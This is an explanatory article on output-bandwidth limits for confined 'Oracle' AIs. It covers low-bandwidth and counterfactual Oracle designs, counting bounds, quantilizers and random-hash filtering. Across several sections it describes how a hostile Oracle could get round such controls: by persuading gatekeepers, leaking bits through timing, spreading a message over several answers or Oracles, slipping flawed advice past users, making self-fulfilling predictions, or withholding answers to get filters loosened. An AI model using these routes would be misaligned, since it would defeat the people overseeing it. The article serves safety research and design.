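# Bandwidth limits on AI outputs: short hints, complex plans and the human checker

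## What an output limit is, and the two dangers it addresses

An output limit is a rule restricting what an artificial intelligence (AI) may send to its users. A strict limit allows only yes or no, while a looser one allows a choice from a list or a few words. Writers on AI safety proposed such rules for an AI that knows more than the person reading its answers and may have aims of its own. The AI has no machinery and no connection to other computers, so it can affect the world only through what that person reads and then does. That person, the checker (some papers say overseer), wants to benefit from the AI's knowledge but cannot follow all of its reasoning or be certain of its motives.

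An AI in this position is an Oracle, meaning that it is only allowed to answer questions. The name doesn't imply that its answers are true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even an Oracle under perfect physical confinement still affects the world through its answers. Blocking the answers entirely would make the AI useless, so an output limit restricts them instead.

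### Counting in bits

An output limit is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally available options. Two such choices allow four possible messages, three allow eight, and n allow 2ⁿ. Conversely, a choice among N options carries log₂(N) bits.

A yes-or-no answer therefore carries 1 bit. An answer picked from a list of 1,024 carries 10 bits, because doubling 1 ten times gives 1,024. *A BOXED AI*, a thought experiment that the pseudonymous writer aphyer posted on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, describes a larger case. Scientists draw up 200 plausible lines of research, and the AI may name the ten that deserve more resources. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ possible sets of ten. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 54.3, so the answer takes 55 whole binary digits. If the scientists asked for the ten in order of merit, the answer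 would carry about 76 bits, because ten items have some 3.6 million possible orders.

For ordinary prose, aphyer uses a rough figure of 10 bits per English word, which is generous. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries about 1 bit per character, after accounting for a reader's ability to guess what comes next. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a matching estimate from language models of 3.7 bits on average per token, the chunk of three or four characters that these models process. At about 1 bit per character, a five-letter word and the space after it carry about 6 bits.

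These averages suit an honest writer, but a writer who wants to slip something past the reader can use unusual words whenever they help. If the writer can choose any word from a vocabulary of 10,000, each word carries about 13 bits. Anyone judging a limit as a safeguard therefore has to count every message it allows, including those with strange wording.

| Output | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
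| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One answer from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| Ten lines of research out of 200, unordered | about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 54.3 |
| A 14,000-word conversation, at 10 bits a word | about 2¹⁴⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ | about 140,000 |

A bit count measures how many different messages the AI could have sent, not how serious their consequences could be. A yes-or-no answer takes one bit whether the question is about tomorrow's rain or about opening a floodgate.

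### Kinds of output limit

The simplest output limit caps the number of characters, words or bits in a message. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe setting the cap by estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm, then permitting only shorter messages. This estimate is hard to make because it depends on how clever the AI is and how gullible the checker is.

A limit on the list of permitted answers makes the checker's job easier, because someone can write out and inspect every allowed message beforehand. The low-bandwidth Oracle is the main proposal of this type. The limit can be tight even when the answers are long. If an AI chooses among thirty-two reports that people wrote in advance, each a hundred pages long, it sends only 5 bits.

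Neither rule achieves much if the checker is allowed to keep asking questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions a day come to 7,300 bits in a year, so a limit may also cap the number of answers over time. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how easily a well-meaning user might get around a cap. Suppose that 5 bits is the longest message anyone trusts, and the question has 1,024 possible answers. The user might be tempted to ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits and a second Oracle for the other 5, but the combined answer may be unsafe even if each half is safe.

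Limits on format deal with information that travels alongside the official answer. A typed "yes" can come with a capital letter, a full stop or a pause before it, and each of these choices can carry information. A checker who notices in which second of a given minute the answer arrives receives nearly 6 bits more than the rule intended. One commenter under *A BOXED AI* calculated that an AI free to choose its moment within a single millisecond has about 137 bits available in a 3-bit answer, if time is counted in its smallest natural unit. No human checker could read a signal that fine, but the commenter was also worried about physical side effects. aphyer proposes putting a simple program between the AI and the checker. The program reads the few permitted bits, ignores everything else, and passes the answer on at the ten-second mark. If nothing has arrived by then, it sends a random answer.

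Caps on the data that may leave a data centre serve another purpose. Security researchers propose them to slow the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

### Two dangers

An untrustworthy AI can do harm through its messages in two ways. It can persuade, frighten or bribe a checker who was determined to keep it confined. It can also send a harmful message that a checker whose judgment is still sound takes at face value and carries out. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, warns of both. He calls the first social engineering, a term from computer security for manipulating people into granting access. For the second, he imagines brilliant technology with "poison pills" in it, a useful design with a harmful part that nobody can detect.

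Persuasion takes many words, as an informal game about confined AIs illustrates. One person plays an AI in a box, another plays a gatekeeper who can release it, and they talk by text. Armstrong reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, talked his way out in three of five attempts, although each gatekeeper stood to gain ten dollars by refusing. According to LessWrong's page on AI boxing, Justin Corwin played 26 such games, and both men won many but not all of theirs. This is thin evidence about real AIs, because the players were human, the stakes were small, and Yudkowsky has not published his transcripts. But it does show that the winning side could write at length. One gatekeeper who gave way put the conversation at around 14,000 words. A player limited to a single bit could not tell a story, offer a bargain or answer an objection. To illustrate this, aphyer asks readers whether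 they would let the AI out if it sent only "no", or if it sent only "yes". Few people would do so in either case.

Now suppose that a water authority asks the Oracle which of two dam designs to build. Design B has a flaw that the Oracle has found but the engineers have missed. The Oracle answers "B", the engineers believe it and build that design, and some years later the dam fails. The engineers asked a sensible question, and nobody's loyalties changed. The answer was only one bit long, so a stricter limit would have meant not asking the question at all.

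An output limit does reduce the second danger where the AI would otherwise have written the design itself. A full blueprint with a concealed fault takes many thousands of bits, so an AI limited to ten bits cannot send one. The remaining danger is that one of the options was already harmful. To protect itself, the water authority has to make sure both designs are good or test the answer before anyone relies on it. Testing is easier for a short hint than for a long plan whose steps all depend on one another. Armstrong similarly thinks that an Oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" (1.6 bits) would need considerably longer to mount a successful campaign of social engineering, but could still push human development in a direction of its choosing through the content of its answers.

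Both dangers can lead to the AI's release, but in different ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke list feigned benevolence, blackmail and bribery among the ways an Oracle might get free, along with answers that change the world in small ways that lead to its release later. A commenter under *A BOXED AI* gives an extreme example, in which giving one answer rather than the other sets off a chain of accidents that ends with burglars breaking in and letting the AI out. The AI persuades no one in that story. The example is far-fetched for any actual machine, since the AI would have to foresee the whole chain, but it shows why a gatekeeper who resists all persuasion is not a complete defence.

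Armstrong also mentions a hazard that fits neither description. An Oracle might become so important to the economy that people are afraid to switch it off, whatever it does. An output limit affects that hazard only by making the Oracle less useful.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal to confine a powerful AI and use only its results is older than most of this literature. Vinge (1993), in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, attributes it to the engineer Eric Drexler and rejects it. He asks the reader to imagine being locked at home with limited data access to the outside, under masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argues that the prisoner, with years of their own time to think, would find a way out. This is a serious objection to relying on physical confinement, but it has less force against a very tight output limit, because an AI restricted to yes or no can give only one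 of those two answers, however long it thinks. The objection regains some force when the AI is asked many questions, since it then has time to plan the whole series of answers.

The name came later, and LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up a challenge from the philosopher David Chalmers and tried to state the "confinement problem" formally. His protocol aimed for a more secure enclosure that might delay harm rather than prevent it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined various methods of controlling an Oracle and concluded that such an AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but would remain potentially dangerous.

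Armstrong's shorter paper, which refers readers to the joint one for the full analysis, explains why such imperfect precautions are still worth taking. Libertarians and communists would agree that a safe Oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, even though they would disagree about what values a safe autonomous AI should have. The Oracle's builders therefore have much less to specify. The shorter paper gives output limits only one paragraph, among the methods that restrict what the AI can do rather than what it wants. Armstrong rates limits on the AI's input lower, because a very capable system could infer a great deal from any question.

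The output limit, once described in only a paragraph, had by 2017 become a separate design, one of two that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed. They assume the worst case, in which an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle wants to escape and at least one message it could send would free it, and they ask what its owners could still safely let it say.

How long a message must be to talk someone into opening the box is an open question. According to aphyer, one bit seems too little, while 140,000 bits were enough for one human to persuade another, so the threshold lies somewhere between. That range is very wide, and it concerns only persuasion; the dam failed after a one-bit answer. An Oracle is also least useful when limited to one bit, and aphyer concedes that a single yes or no is a poor return on so large an expense. Anyone who proposes an output limit therefore has to ask whether a message short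 enough to be safe can still contain enough information to be useful.

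## The low-bandwidth Oracle: answers from a permitted list

With the low-bandwidth Oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke try to get useful work from messages short enough to be safe. In their worst case, the Oracle would try to get out of its box because it acts to gain a reward, a numerical score defined by its builders, and could take control of that score once outside. If it could write anything, it would send a message that gets it released instead of the right answer. The users therefore list the outputs that they believe could not lead to release, and the Oracle can only choose from this list, called L.

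The users first write down the question, the list and a rule for scoring the answer. The Oracle then picks one entry from the list. The users read it, act on it if they wish, and wait until they can tell how good it was. Finally, they score it and shut the Oracle down before anyone asks another question.

If L contains no dangerous output, no single answer can release the Oracle, whatever its motives. A hostile Oracle can still choose the worst option on the list.

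### Building the list

The users can build L by inspecting every answer they permit, or by estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and permitting everything shorter. Estimating K takes less work and allows answers that nobody thought of beforehand, but safety then depends entirely on the estimate not being too high.

K is hard to determine. Finding one harmful message proves that K is no greater than that message's length, but proving that K is greater than some length requires ruling out every message up to that length. There are only 32 messages of exactly 5 bits, but about a million of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40. An estimate of K is most useful for long messages, but there are too many of them for anyone to check it by reading them all.

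Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an Oracle. One entrant suggested asking directly for K, the smallest number of bits a malevolent AI would need to send to do humanity significant harm. But an Oracle that stands to gain from release would do better to overstate K, and nobody could test its answer without risking the harm.

Experiments on weaker systems might provide some evidence. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training some chess programs to help a player win and others to make the player lose, without telling the player which kind is giving advice. An adviser could send one suggested move, several moves, or moves with reasons, so experimenters could measure how much a longer message helps a hostile adviser. The paper, which Armstrong co-authored, treats the effect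 of message length as an open question. A result from chess would be weak evidence about K, since K concerns a far more capable adviser and much worse outcomes than a lost game. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that users who are unsure may have to settle for a much smaller list than they would like.

### Scoring the choice

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the scoring with a choice of stocks. L is a list of companies, and the Oracle names the one whose stock it expects to gain most over a set period. When the period ends, the users rank all the companies by their gains. If |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one, the reward is

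R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1).

With a thousand companies to choose from, the answer carries just under 10 bits. The Oracle's reward is the share of the other 999 companies that its chosen company outperforms. This is 1 for the best performer, 0 for the worst, and 750/999, or about 0.75, for the company that finishes 250th.

A comparison with one random rival can estimate the same fraction when a full ranking would cost too much. *Contest* describes a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The Oracle names project A, and the funder picks project B at random. The funder supports both for a year and rewards the Oracle if A turns out better. The chance that A beats a random rival equals the share of rivals that A would beat in a full ranking. The Oracle therefore has the same reason to choose well, and the funder pays for two projects instead of a million.

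Armstrong and O'Rourke ask only that the scoring rule be "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer to the question also has the highest expected reward. The other answers can be out of order. A rule can fail to meet even this requirement when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that L contains a water company whose stock will certainly gain 5 percent and a drug company whose stock has a one-in-ten chance of gaining 200 percent and otherwise loses 5 percent. The drug company's average gain is 15.5 percent, but the water company does better nine times in ten, so naming the water company has the higher expected reward. An investor who wanted the highest average gain would get the wrong advice.

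### Why the reward must end with the answer

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs are episodic. An episode consists of one question, one answer and one reward, and the Oracle must not care about anything that happens after the episode ends. *Contest* adds that nobody may ask the Oracle another question until the episode ends.

Without this condition, the list offers much less protection. Suppose an Oracle answers a hundred questions, each from a list of 32, and tries to maximize its total reward. Its answers can together carry 500 bits, enough to spell out a message that nobody has examined. If each answer earns at most 1, the Oracle loses at most 100 by sending that message, and if the message led to its release, the Oracle could then give itself any score. An Oracle that tries to maximize only the reward for its current answer gains nothing from a message spread over many answers.

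People disagree about whether anyone can build an AI with such narrow aims. A commenter under *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's announcement of the two designs, asked whether he was assuming that the AI would behave well. Armstrong replied that the builders choose the Oracle's reward function, so in theory they can define it over a single episode and train the Oracle in the same way. In the comments under *Contest*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that this kind of argument shows only that manipulation would not increase the Oracle's reward under the intended reward function. He wanted an argument that training would find a model that does not manipulate. Another commenter, evhub, pointed out that an AI that cares only about its own reward could look almost identical in tests to one that cares equally about the rewards of its copies.

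This doubt is much more serious for a series of answers than for one. A single choice from a safe list is safe even if training has gone wrong, but the safety of a hundred choices depends on the Oracle not planning across them.

### Answers that bring about what they name

Users read the Oracle's answer before they can score it, so the answer may change the result. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people heard it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains why an Oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make such predictions, and illustrates the danger with a highly trusted Oracle that forecasts the stock market.

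Even a one-bit answer can do harm. Suppose a regulator asks the Oracle whether a bank will still be open at the end of the month, publishes the answer, and rewards the Oracle for being right. If the answer is "yes", or if nothing is announced, the bank has a 90 percent chance of surviving. If the answer is "no", depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 95 percent chance of failing. The Oracle is more likely to be right if it answers "no", so it gives that answer, and a bank that would probably have survived probably fails.

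The problem grows with the Oracle's freedom to choose its words. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an Oracle with this freedom may well find a phrasing that turns its answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy. A short list removes most of those phrasings. *Contest* concedes that a low-bandwidth Oracle's answer is still a self-confirming prediction, but argues that the scope for manipulation is small because the Oracle has so few answers to choose from. That is true on average, but a short list would not have saved the bank. Anyone drawing up a list has to ask what would happen if people believed each entry, even when the wording looks harmless.

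An announcement can also make a prediction fail. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) considers how likely this is when the forecaster is a recognised oracle with significant influence on the market. In the stock-picking example, investors who hear that a company is about to rise will buy at once and push up the price. If the users measure the gain from before the announcement, the prediction helps make itself true. If they measure it from afterwards, there may be no gain left. One sample question in *Contest* has the programmer invest discreetly in the chosen company, which keeps both effects small.

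It is safer to ask about events that the answer cannot influence. One entry in the contest asks whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area within a certain time. If the Oracle answers "no", the users shut it down without a reward. If it answers "yes", its reward is 1/p − 1 if the earthquake comes and −1 if it does not, where p is a probability that the users choose. If the Oracle puts the chance of an earthquake at q, its expected reward for answering "yes" is q/p − 1, which is positive only if q is greater than p. With p set at 10 percent, the reward is 9 for a correct "yes" and −1 for a false one, so the Oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering "yes" whenever it thinks the chance is above 10 percent.

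### Two safe halves of an unsafe answer

A list short enough to inspect is often too short to answer the question. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, users split a 10-bit answer between two 5-bit Oracles. Each half comes from the permitted list L, whose 32 entries the users have examined, but the whole answer is one of the 1,024 pairs in L × L, and nobody has examined those pairs.

Two items on a permitted list can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. A list of 32 cleaning products may be safe as a source of single recommendations and still include both bleach and ammonia, which produce poisonous gas when mixed.

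Two Oracles might also produce a dangerous pair of answers on purpose. If the users cannot check the first half until they have the second, neither Oracle has been rewarded by the time the users read the whole answer. Each Oracle can then contribute half of a message that gets both released, and both can get far more reward than a correct answer would have given them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to verify each part before asking for the next. The users run the first Oracle, confirm that its 5 bits are right, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. The first Oracle gains nothing from a dangerous message finished after its reward is settled. The users also have less to inspect, because the first 5 bits leave only 32 possible complete answers, and they can read all of these before the second Oracle chooses.

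The remedy works only if the parts of an answer make sense separately. Engineers looking for a fault in a large program could ask which of 32 modules contains it, test that module to confirm the fault, and then ask which of the module's 32 routines is causing it. They couldn't test half a password this way, because a lock opens only when the whole password is entered.

### The counterfactual Oracle

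Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, can give answers of any length, but it can earn a reward for an answer only if nobody reads it.

After the Oracle has produced its answer, a random device decides whether to show it to the users. Perhaps one time in a hundred, the device hides the answer, which Armstrong calls an erasure. The users carry on without it, and once the outcome is known, an automatic process compares the hidden answer with the facts and sets the Oracle's reward. Otherwise, the users read the answer and the Oracle receives the same fixed reward whatever it wrote. The Oracle therefore cannot raise its reward by manipulating readers, and its best policy is to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it. Asked about the bank, it would answer "yes", because the bank will probably survive if there is no announcement.

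The two designs also differ in when the episode ends. As Armstrong explains under *Oracle paper*, a counterfactual Oracle's episode ends before the user reads its answer, if she reads it at all. A low-bandwidth Oracle's episode has to stay open while people read the answer and act on it, since its reward depends on what happens next. Only the list prevents it from using that time to get itself released. The counterfactual Oracle has no such list, so its safety depends entirely on its caring only about the intended reward.

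Users must not repeat a question after an erasure. If they kept asking until they saw an answer, the Oracle would have to base its answers on a world in which every attempt had been erased. With three attempts and a one-in-a-hundred chance of erasure each time, the chance of that is one in a million, and Armstrong expects that the user in such a world would be frustrated and behave very oddly. He would rather make erasures less common than allow repeated questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer.

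A contest participant called cousin_it found another weakness. He had proposed asking the Oracle to predict the most useful message that its users would write to their past selves after a week without its answer. He then saw that if a hostile AI took power during that week, it could write the message itself, and the Oracle would deliver it to the present by predicting it accurately. If other Oracles were making predictions over overlapping periods, the message could travel back from one to the next, perhaps from decades ahead. cousin_it later agreed that the chain would break if, after an erasure, everyone stopped using Oracles for as long as the hidden prediction covered, but a message could still travel back a single step.

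He thought that low-bandwidth Oracles had a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the list contains several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI from taking over. The Oracle might recommend a different one, because a victorious AI could set the Oracle's reward to the maximum.

A counterfactual Oracle can draft an essay or predict next year's research, provided that people would later produce something to compare its answer with. It cannot predict what will happen once its answer is public, and *Contest* warns that the answer might not mean anything real to readers, since it describes a world they do not live in. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true. If a counterfactual Oracle predicts many accidents at a junction and the council then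 rebuilds it, the Oracle's score does not suffer when the accidents never happen. A low-bandwidth Oracle scored on accuracy would do better by not predicting any accident that a warning could prevent.

### Which questions fit a list

Many contest entrants found it hard to meet the conditions of the list design. After seeing some early entries, Armstrong added an instruction to state how long each episode would last and how the users would calculate the result. One participant submitted questions including which direction of AI safety work was best and whether a safe superintelligent AI was theoretically possible. Armstrong answered that none of the questions could go to a low-bandwidth Oracle, which needs a list of answers. The question about superintelligence does have an obvious list, "yes" and "no", but there is no date by which anyone could score the answer.

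Another entrant proposed asking the Oracle whether to release an AI that its makers were already convinced was safe. A commenter objected that there was no obvious way to reward a correct judgement and advised, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." The proposal also breaks the basic rule for L, because a "yes" leads to the release of an AI.

Entries that did fit the design had users choose among things they could go and examine.

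| Entry | Permitted answers | How the users score the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Criticism | Possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI | They pursue the chosen line and a random one, then judge which was more useful |
| Pre-Crime 2 | Places to look for evidence of a serious crime | They search there and rate the seriousness of any crime they uncover |
| Bug Finder | Locations in a program, each paired with a type of fault | Experts look there and rate the seriousness of any fault they find |
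| Evacuation! | Sets of neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster | They compare the costs of the evacuation with its benefits |

In June 2020 Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai and William_S shared the low-bandwidth prize, Wei Dai for Pre-Crime 2 and William_S for Plan Criticism. Wei Dai also won the counterfactual prize for suggesting ways to speed up difficult human work by having the Oracle predict what people would have achieved.

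Some of these lists are too long to inspect entry by entry. Pre-Crime 2 has about 1.5 trillion possible locations, or 40 bits, if the Earth's land surface is divided into squares ten metres across, even before the Oracle specifies a basement or a browser history. The safety of Pre-Crime 2 depends on every answer having the same form and on the police responding in the same limited way, with a more intrusive search only if the first one finds enough evidence. Evacuation! allows any combination of neighbourhoods, so forty neighbourhoods give about a trillion possible answers. Some of those answers, such as emptying an entire city for no reason, would do serious harm by themselves.

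Plan Criticism can use a much shorter list because people write the possible criticisms. Its weakness is the scoring. Researchers who know which criticism the Oracle chose may work harder on it or judge it more kindly, and the Oracle could take this into account when choosing.

Another entrant proposed a way around that bias for a list of a million experiments. The Oracle ranks them all, and a simple program keeps the ranking secret and picks three experiments at random. People carry out those three, and independent experts rank them by how much practical knowledge they produced. After the experts finish, the program reveals which of the three the Oracle had ranked highest and lowest, along with the Oracle's overall top ten in random order. The Oracle earns a reward only if its ranking agrees with the experts' ranking. The secrecy protects the judging, but the top ten alone carries about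 178 bits, compared with 10 bits for one criticism chosen from a list of 1,024.

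## How much harm a fixed number of bits can do

The danger of a 10-bit or 178-bit answer depends partly on how risky a randomly chosen permitted message would be. Once users have estimated that risk, a short calculation gives an upper bound on how much a hostile AI could increase it by choosing the message deliberately.

### The counting bound

Suppose the AI may send any one of N messages, where N = 2ᵏ for a limit of k bits. Let d(m) be the chance of a disaster if the users receive message m. Now replace the AI with a fair lottery over the same messages. The chance of a disaster under the lottery, p, is the average of the separate chances:

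p = (d(1) + d(2) + … + d(N)) / N.

The separate chances therefore add up to N × p. None of them is negative, so no single one can exceed the total:

worst d(m) ≤ N × p = 2ᵏ × p.

Compared with choosing a message at random, an AI that always picks the worst one can multiply the risk by at most the number of messages. It reaches that maximum only when exactly one message is dangerous. If every message is equally risky, the AI's choice makes no difference.

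Suppose p is one in a billion. With 10 bits there are 1,024 messages, so the worst one has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With 30 bits there are more than a billion messages, so the bound rises above 1 and offers no protection, since no probability can be higher than 1.

| Limit | Messages | Worst case if p is one in a billion | Worst case if p is one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
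| 1 bit | 2 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5 bits | 32 | 1 in 31 million | 1 in 310 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10 |
| 20 bits | about a million | about 1 in 950 | no protection |
| 30 bits | about a billion | no protection | no protection |

Users can also start from the highest risk they would accept, r, and work out how many bits to allow. The bound keeps the risk at or below r as long as k is no more than log₂(r/p). If p is one in a billion and r is one in a million, this limit is 9.97, so they can allow 9 whole bits. They don't need to know which message is dangerous, though they would need to know that to find the length of the shortest harmful message.

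The bound holds even if the AI knows far more than its users. In any state of the world, the risk from the worst message is at most the sum of the risks from all the messages. Averaging that sum over every state the users consider possible gives N × p again.

Statisticians use the same argument to limit false findings. An analyst who keeps testing new ideas on one dataset will eventually find a pattern that exists only in that data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) considers an analysis that would have at most a β chance of misleading the analyst if it were chosen in advance. If the results of all the earlier steps fit into k bits, they can lead the analyst to at most 2ᵏ different analyses, so the chance of being misled is at most 2ᵏ × β. The proof makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. For an Oracle, the facts it knows correspond to the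 data, and the users' reaction to its message to the final analysis.

The bound's most important assumption is that the message is the AI's only influence on the world. An output can carry information besides its visible content, so the true number of bits may exceed the nominal number. The bound must be calculated from the true number, and it doubles with each extra bit.

A filtering program like the one aphyer proposed can limit the number of bits that get through in each message from a language model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) calculates this limit as log₂(|D| + 1) bits per message, where D is the list of permitted outputs. The limit holds even when an attacker has written the model's instructions. A list of 31 commands would let through at most 5 bits per message. Later processing can't restore what the program has removed, because processing a message never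 adds information about its source.

The bound also assumes that people would react to a message the same way no matter who chose it. Residents may ignore an evacuation order they know came from a dice roll but obey the same order from a trusted Oracle. So p in the formula must be the risk from a random message that the users believe the Oracle chose.

Estimating p is the hardest part. To be 95 percent confident that it is below one in a billion, a tester would have to send about three billion random messages without a disaster. Nobody can run that test when one failure would be catastrophic, so people have to estimate p by judgement. The calculation then uses that estimate to limit the risk from deliberately chosen messages, and any error in the estimate carries over to the limit.

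### Selection pressure and quantilizers

The number of messages an AI can choose from limits its selection pressure, which is how far its choice departs from a random draw in order to serve some aim. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures selection pressure in bits as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that a random draw would do at least as well. If p is one in 1,024, the selection pressure is 10 bits, and if p is one in a trillion, it is about 40 bits. Yudkowsky points out that shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

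An output limit works from outside the AI to cap selection pressure. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed building a cap into the AI itself. Her design, the quantilizer, starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the quantilizer ranks these actions by how well it predicts they will serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction, q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth.

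Taylor was concerned about goals that leave out something important. MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with nothing in its goal against crashing the market. A system that looks for the most profitable strategy may find one that causes a crash. A quantilizer is less likely to choose such a strategy, because people rarely trade that way and so it has little weight among ordinary actions.

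*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the guarantee precisely. If an action has probability D(a) among the ordinary actions, a quantilizer picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the ordinary actions, which is 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. These limits correspond to at most 3.3 and 6.6 bits of selection pressure.

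The counting bound gives the same guarantee when an AI chooses from a list. Suppose people write N plans and a hostile AI picks one. It can pick a particular plan only if somebody wrote it, and the chance of that is at most N times the chance that any one person would write it. With 1,024 plans, the AI can make a given plan at most 1,024 times as likely, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024.

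The usefulness of the result depends on what the AI chooses from. With 10 bits, it can pick the least garbled of 1,024 random strings of letters or the best of 1,024 bridge designs by competent engineers.

The guarantee on harm can fail if hidden benefits offset hidden harms. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unnoticed benefit worth 100 and the other half do unnoticed damage worth 100. The average effect is zero, so ordinary actions look harmless. Yet a 0.5-quantilizer might pick only from the damaging half and do 100 worth of damage every time. Carey shows that a quantilizer's guarantee needs a ceiling on the hidden benefits and weakens as that ceiling rises. The counting bound avoids this problem because a chance of disaster cannot be negative.

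Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games whose scoring rules did not quite match the designer's intent. In the pinball game, for example, a program could keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Programs that simply maximized the score exploited such flaws in all three games, and the quantilizers did better at the intended task. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat programs that imitated human play in a game about a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. These were small programs with no hostile aims, so the results are evidence about whether limited selection is useful, but they don't show how well the guarantee would hold against a capable adversary.

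### Limiting the choice instead of the length

An AI can write a long output and still have little choice about what it contains. Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) proposes letting an untrusted Oracle write at length while a random filter leaves it only a few outputs to choose from.

The method suits tasks where a program can test whether an output is acceptable, even if acceptable outputs are hard to find. For example, a user might ask for software that must pass a large set of tests. A huge number of different programs would pass, and a few of them might contain a hidden way for the Oracle to escape. Fischer argues that an output must be very unusual to serve a hidden aim as well as the stated one, so dangerous outputs should be a tiny share of the acceptable ones. If users keep only a few acceptable outputs, chosen at random, they will probably discard the dangerous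 ones.

Suppose 1,000,000 outputs are acceptable and 10 of those are dangerous. If the users keep each output with a chance of 1 in 100,000, an average of 10 acceptable outputs remain. The expected number of dangerous outputs that remain is 10/100,000, so the chance that any remain is at most 1 in 10,000.

The users can avoid writing out the million outputs by randomly choosing a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible text a number from 1 to m, as if at random. Here m is 100,000. They give the rule to the Oracle and ask for an acceptable output whose number is 1, and a program then checks both conditions. Fischer took the idea from the computing puzzles that secure some cryptocurrencies, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

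The filter could remove every acceptable output. The hash functions that Fischer recommends guarantee only that any two texts get their numbers independently, and under that guarantee the chance of losing them all is at most 10 percent in this example. If all million numbers were independent, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

The counting bound gives the same figure for the danger. A random draw from all the acceptable outputs would be dangerous 1 time in 100,000, and the Oracle has about 10 to choose from, so the chance of a dangerous output is at most about 1 in 10,000. The software might be thousands of lines long, but a choice among 10 versions carries only 3.3 bits, or 3.5 if the Oracle can also send nothing. When m equals the number of acceptable outputs, about one remains, and the result is close to a random draw from all the acceptable outputs. A quantilizer would also make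 such a draw if its ordinary actions were equally likely and its best fraction were exactly the acceptable outputs.

Users should choose an m far above the number of dangerous outputs but below the number of acceptable ones, so they need a rough estimate of both. Fischer suggests estimating the number of acceptable outputs from similar, easier problems with known solutions. He expects suitable values of m to span many orders of magnitude but concedes that it isn't clear how to pick one in practice.

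An Oracle could exploit this uncertainty by claiming to have found nothing. The users might conclude that their filter was too strict and relax it. In the example, lowering m to 100 would leave a roughly 10 percent chance that a dangerous output was available, and lowering it to 10 would raise that to 65 percent. As a defence, Fischer proposes comparing several Oracles, since one that answers would expose another that was holding back. He admits that this would fail if every sufficiently capable Oracle withheld answers in the same circumstances. He regards the method as a last resort and would prefer that nobody built such an Oracle.

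### When the risk is already high

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting under *How to safely use an optimizer*, disputes the premise that dangerous outputs are rare. Computer systems are insecure unless somebody works hard to secure them, so most plans that involve computers will contain a weakness. In Gwern's example, users ask an Oracle with no hostile intentions for a plan to cure cancer, and they find no trace of scheming in the plan. It includes several databases, but the Oracle has no reason to mention passwords, and nobody sets proper ones. Outsiders find the databases, copy the Oracle and publish it.

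A random filter does not protect against a common fault. If 100,000 of the million acceptable outputs are dangerous, a single output drawn at random has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If the Oracle can choose among ten random outputs, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous rises to 65 percent.

Fischer agrees that users should keep to goals for which most acceptable outputs are safe, and considers this a limitation of every method that restrains an AI's selection pressure. He still thinks removing outputs designed by a superintelligent adversary is extremely valuable. That would leave accidental faults and openings for human attackers, which he expects to be much easier to deal with. In the cancer case, the users could keep the Oracle off the internet and run the plan on another machine. Gwern replied that people had already connected language models to the internet despite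 such advice.

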